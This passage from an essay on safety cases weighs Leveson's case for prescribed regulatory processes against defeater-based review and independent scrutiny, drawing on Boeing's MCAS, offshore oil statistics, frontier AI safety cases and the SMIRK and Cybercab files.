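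Leveson prefers regulators to prescribe a process. In the mailing-list message *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose which evidence to present. This is too optimistic, because even when a process requires a hazard analysis, people still have to make the judgements in it. Boeing was following a prescribed process when it underestimated the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation.

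Accident statistics don't settle the dispute. Leveson's 2011 paper on safety cases stated that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so a fair test would compare similar companies in the same industry. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found hardly any such research. The three work on safety cases themselves, and they concede that nobody has shown that money spent on safety cases improves safety more than it would if spent elsewhere.

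Recent proposals make looking for flaws part of preparing a safety case. Hawkins proposes that the team stop after each step of the argument to look for reasons it might be wrong, known as defeaters, and later submit the whole case to an independent reviewer. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each defeater and report that using it exposed hidden assumptions in two case studies. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that developers will argue for their own system and recommends a systematic search for defeaters to balance this.

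Filling in a form can also become a routine exercise, and a team can fill it with doubts that are easy to answer. It matters more that someone with no stake in the product reads the case and has the power to reject it. SMIRK's case has obvious gaps, but its developers disclosed most of them, and a reader can find the mismatch between 1 and 3 per cent in an afternoon. The Cybercab's public file contains nothing a reader can check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) note that developers can't resolve every doubt, so an honest case has to list the ones that remain. An authority can then act on a particular doubt, for example by keeping a car out of towns until its maker has better evidence about partly hidden pedestrians.
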